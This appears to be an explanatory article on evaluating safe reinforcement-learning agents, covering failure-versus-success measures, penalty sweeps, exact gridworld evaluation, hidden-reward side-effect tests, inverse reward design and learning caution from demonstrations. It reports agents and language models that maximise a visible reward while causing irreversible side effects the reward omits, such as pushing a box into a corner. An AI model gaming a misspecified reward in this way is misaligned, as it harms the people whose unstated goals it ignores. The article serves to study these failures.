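The alternative is to report what the agent does, without weights. Every episode ends at the goal, in an unsafe state or at the time limit, and two of these three probabilities determine the third. The table adds the length of a successful trip and the number of falls during training, for the two routes and for an agent that stays in the start cell by bumping into the wall:

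| | Short route | Long route | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.9 | 1 | **0** |
| Failure probability | **0.1** | 0 | 0 |
| Moves per successful trip | 4 | 8 | none |
| Falls per 1,000 training episodes | 125 | 55 | 0 |
| Return without a penalty, 50-move limit | 5.2 | 2 | −50 |

A failure probability means little unless it is reported with the probability of reaching the goal, because an agent that never moves avoids every unsafe state but is useless.

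*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) measures safety and progress separately on 5-by-5 grids with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava and 0 if it runs out of time. An agent that reached the goal on half the grids and the lava on the other half would average 0, the same as one that never moved. The paper therefore measures both the share of grids solved and the share that end in catastrophe, and treats running out of time as an acceptable failure.

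Average path length should include only successful trips. Over all episodes, the short route averages 3.8 moves, because a fall ends the episode after two. If the slip probability rose to 0.5, that average would drop to 3, and the route would look faster even though it had become more dangerous.

The training row uses the earlier figures for an agent that already follows the route but makes a random move 10% of the time. A real learner falls more often at first, because it has to find the route. In Leike and colleagues' island grid, both agents learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times in training. A test of the final policy would not have shown this.

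### What a sweep over the penalty shows

Designers often train agents with several penalties and plot each agent's return against its failure probability. On the example grid, penalties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 produce only two distinct points. The short route has a failure probability of 0.1 and a return of 5.2, and the long route has a failure probability of 0 and a return of 2. Trying more penalties adds no points, but varying the error budget traces the whole line between these two.

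A coarse sweep can also miss a good deterministic route. Suppose a third route fails with probability 0.05 and returns 4, while the coin toss has the same risk but returns only 3.6. The third route is the best choice only for penalties between 24 and 40, so a sweep in powers of ten, which tests 10 and then 100, misses it.

A point between the two routes in a sweep may be a result of averaging across training runs. If four of ten runs end on the short route, with a failure probability of 0.1, and six end on the long route, with a failure probability of 0, the mean is 0.04, but none of the ten agents fails at that rate. Plotting each run separately avoids mistaking the average for the behaviour of an actual agent.

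### Exact evaluation on a 5-by-5 grid

On a small board, these measures can be calculated exactly rather than estimated from test episodes. The calculation starts with probability 1 on the start cell, moves it forward one step at a time using the transition probabilities, and adds up how much reaches the goal and how much reaches the unsafe states. For the short route, a probability of 0.1 reaches the pit after two moves and 0.9 reaches the goal after four.

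Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, evaluate their agents this way. The start is in the middle of the left edge, the goal is in the middle of the right edge, and three hazard cells form a barrier between them. The shortest safe path takes eight moves. At each step, the agent makes two choices:

- **A direction.** The regular controller picks it and tries to reach the goal quickly.
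- **A mode.** The emergency controller picks Normal or Shield. In Normal mode, the agent goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and can slip into a hazard. In Shield mode, that probability is only 0.6, but any move that would end in a hazard leaves the agent where it is.

The emergency controller maximises the long-run survival rate. If the agent has a 1% chance of a violation at every step, its chance of surviving $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, and the rate is 0.99. A rate of 1 means that the risk per step vanishes in the long run. For direction $u$ and mode $v$ in cell $i$, with next cell $j$, the update is

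$$Q(i,u,v) \leftarrow Q(i,u,v) + \eta\left[\mathbf{1}\{j \text{ is safe}\}\,\frac{\max_{v'}\min_{u'} Q(j,u',v')}{Q_{\text{ref}}} - Q(i,u,v)\right]$$

where $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is one fixed entry of the table that keeps the values on a stable scale. The minimum over $u'$ makes the emergency controller prepare for the worst direction the regular controller could pick. A step into a hazard has a target of 0, whatever the task rewards are, so the designer has no penalty to choose. The regular controller learns more slowly. It minimises the average number of steps under transition odds that give more weight to cells with good long-term survival.

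The two comparison methods were RCRL, which combines a multiplier with a safety value function, and RESPO, which estimates the probability of a future violation. Each method trained for 150,000 steps with 100 random seeds. Lin and colleagues then switched off exploration and followed the probabilities for up to 60 decisions, which is ample because an agent that always used Shield would need roughly 15 on average.

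Lin and colleagues report that their method had a violation probability of exactly zero and a substantial probability of reaching the goal. RCRL and RESPO reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities. The results were similar on a simplified driving task with 169 safe states, although that task doesn't meet the assumptions of the convergence proof.

A zero from exact calculation is stronger evidence than a run of test episodes without a fall. But zero is easy to achieve in this task, because an agent that always selects Shield cannot fail. The experiment tests whether an agent learns to use Shield near the hazards, and all three methods had access to it. The evaluation may also have hurt the comparison methods, because it replaced their random policies with the most probable choice. On the example grid, this would turn a policy that takes the short route 51% of the time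 into one that always takes it.

Lin and colleagues evaluated saved policies and didn't count the fourth measure, violations during training, when the emergency controller picked a random mode 10% of the time. Their safety guarantee also covers only the policy that the learner approaches in the limit, and it requires that some choice of modes can prevent all violations.

### Hazards missing from the reward

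All these measures count only what the error function flags. If the designer forgets a hazard, the agent can have a failure probability of zero and still do damage. Leike and colleagues built their hidden scoring rules to expose this kind of gap.

In their side-effects grid, a box blocks the direct way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, from which nobody can push it back, or take a longer way and push it sideways. The visible reward covers only the time taken and the goal. The hidden score also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which tests language agents on five of the boards, gives the totals:

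| | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box down | **45** | 35 |
| Take the detour | 43 | **43** |

The detour lowers the agent's return by only 2 points, so any penalty above 2 for a stuck box would have made the detour the better choice. The agent pushes the box into the corner because the reward has no such penalty, and raising the other penalties can't change that.

In the lava grid, the visible reward and hidden score are identical, but the board changes after training. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge. In the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower, so an agent that has memorised its moves walks into the lava.

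In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow, an extended deep Q-network. Both earned high visible rewards on the side-effects grid and ignored whether the box could be moved back. On the shifted lava grid, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the 100-step limit, losing 100 points. The average return doesn't show how many agents did each, although only running into the lava is dangerous.

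### Language models on the same boards

On text versions of the same two boards, the four language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested had these average scores:

| Model | Box grid, visible | Box grid, hidden | Shifted lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | −6.5 |

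Under the original scoring rule, an agent can lose at most 10 points per episode in the box grid, and the models' average losses ranged from 6.4 to 9.5. The box must therefore have ended up stuck in at least 64% of GPT-5-mini's episodes and at least 95% of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's. Çağatan and Zhao nevertheless don't treat the box grid as a case of a large gap between the two scores.

The lava scores are higher than those from 2017, but the episodes were half as long, so an agent that only bumped into walls lost 50 points instead of 100. The average of −54.7 is below −50, so some of those episodes must have ended in the lava. GPT-5-mini sometimes crossed correctly and sometimes moved up too early because it misjudged where the gap was. None of the four models came close to the best possible score of about 40.

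Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, using four boards that did not include the box grid. Training raised the visible reward, but the hidden score stayed the same or fell. They argue that the models were already capable enough to find a locally rewarding strategy and settled on it before they came across the safe one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and an entropy bonus didn't solve the problem. This is consistent with the rewards in the box grid, where a better learner finds the 45-point route more reliably.

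*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) studied the same question on larger and more varied boards. Its baseline agents performed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

One response is a general penalty for side effects, which needs no list of hazards. The penalty grows the further the world ends up from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues point out that if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, this penalty discourages the agent from preventing it, or gives the agent a reason to undo its own work afterwards. They suggest penalising irreversible changes instead, which would cover the box in the corner, but leave the details to future research.

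### The written reward as evidence

An agent can also account for the possibility that its designer forgot something. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer writes the reward for a map of dirt and grass, and doesn't consider lava because the map has none. The robot then moves to a map where 5% of the cells are lava, and if it follows the reward as written, it may drive straight through them.

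Their agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour *on the map they had in mind*. If $w^*$ stands for the true weights on the terrain types and $\tilde w$ for the written ones, the assumption is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ counts how much of each terrain the robot crosses on the designer's map when it follows the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights. The robot crosses no lava on that map, so the lava count is 0 and the true weight of lava doesn't affect the formula's value. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass and dirt, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

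Suppose the designer of the example grid wrote the reward for a board without a pit, and the agent considers pit penalties of 0 and 50 equally likely because the written reward doesn't favour either value. If the agent averages over them, it plans with a penalty of 25, at which the short route scores 2.7 and beats the long one. If it plans for the worst case, it uses a penalty of 50, at which the short route scores 0.2, and it takes the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because averaging would discard the uncertainty that the inference had uncovered.

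An agent that plans for the worst case needs a reference point, because adding the same amount of each terrain feature to every option can change which option has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which is best on average. In a preliminary comparison, the terrain counts from the designer's map worked best as the reference point.

The main experiment measured how often the robot entered lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The method also worked in a variant where two sensors gave matching readings on the designer's map but conflicting readings on lava. In a harder version, the robot received 50 noisy measurements per cell and no feature for lava. The method still helped when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt,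 grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava cells as target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured only lava entries, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. This matters because they concede that their robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold. They suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly during inference.

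The candidates for the true reward must include one that penalises the forgotten hazard. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that these candidates can come from a wider set than the rewards the designer could have written, so they can include a penalty for lava even if the designer had no way to express one.

### Learning caution from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the error function, but experts can show how to do the task safely. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, propose SafeQIL for this case. The agent sees the task reward $r_d$ but no error signal. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. With $I(s)$ for this estimate, the agent learns from

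$$R = I(s)\,r_d(s,a) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,r_s(s)$$

where $r_s$ is a safety reward of zero or less. In familiar states the agent earns the task reward, and in unfamiliar ones it gets the safety reward instead.

SafeQIL also limits the Q-values of unfamiliar states. It finds the most similar demonstrated state, uses the value of the expert's action there as a cap, and adds the squared excess over that cap to the training loss. Suppose experts on the example grid always take the long route. The closest demonstrated state to the slippery cell is the start, where the expert's move is worth 2. If the cap holds exactly, crossing is worth at most 2 instead of 6.2. Moving right from the start is then worth at most −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent moves up, although no one labelled the pit as unsafe.

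Earlier methods scored a whole trajectory by multiplying the safety estimates of its steps. Eight steps estimated at 0.9 each give a score of 0.43, and a single step near 0 brings the whole score near 0. Papadopoulos and Vouros score each step separately, so an agent that has strayed from familiar states can still gain by returning to them.

The SafeQIL paper compares the method with existing algorithms for imitation and for learning constraints from demonstrations, on benchmark tasks with increasingly complex constraints, and reports advantages over them. Its proof that unfamiliar moves have lower values assumes that the discriminator outputs only yes or no. The network outputs probabilities, for which the inequality can fail, so SafeQIL enforces it through the loss.

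The proof also assumes that the safety reward never exceeds the task reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros call this harmless because all task rewards could be made positive, but adding a constant to the rewards can change the best policy on a grid where the agent decides how long the episode lasts. If the rewards are left unchanged and $r_s = 0$, the agent could avoid the step reward of −1 by entering unfamiliar cells. On the example grid, the safety reward would have to be below −1.

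A more basic problem is that the discriminator measures familiarity instead of danger. The two cells between the slippery cell and the goal are harmless, but experts who take the long route never visit them, so SafeQIL would treat them like the pit. The opposite mistake is worse. If the experts take the short route and the designer keeps only the trips that ended safely, every demonstration crosses the slippery cell without a fall, so the agent would learn that the cell is safe whether the slip probability is 0.1 or 0.5.
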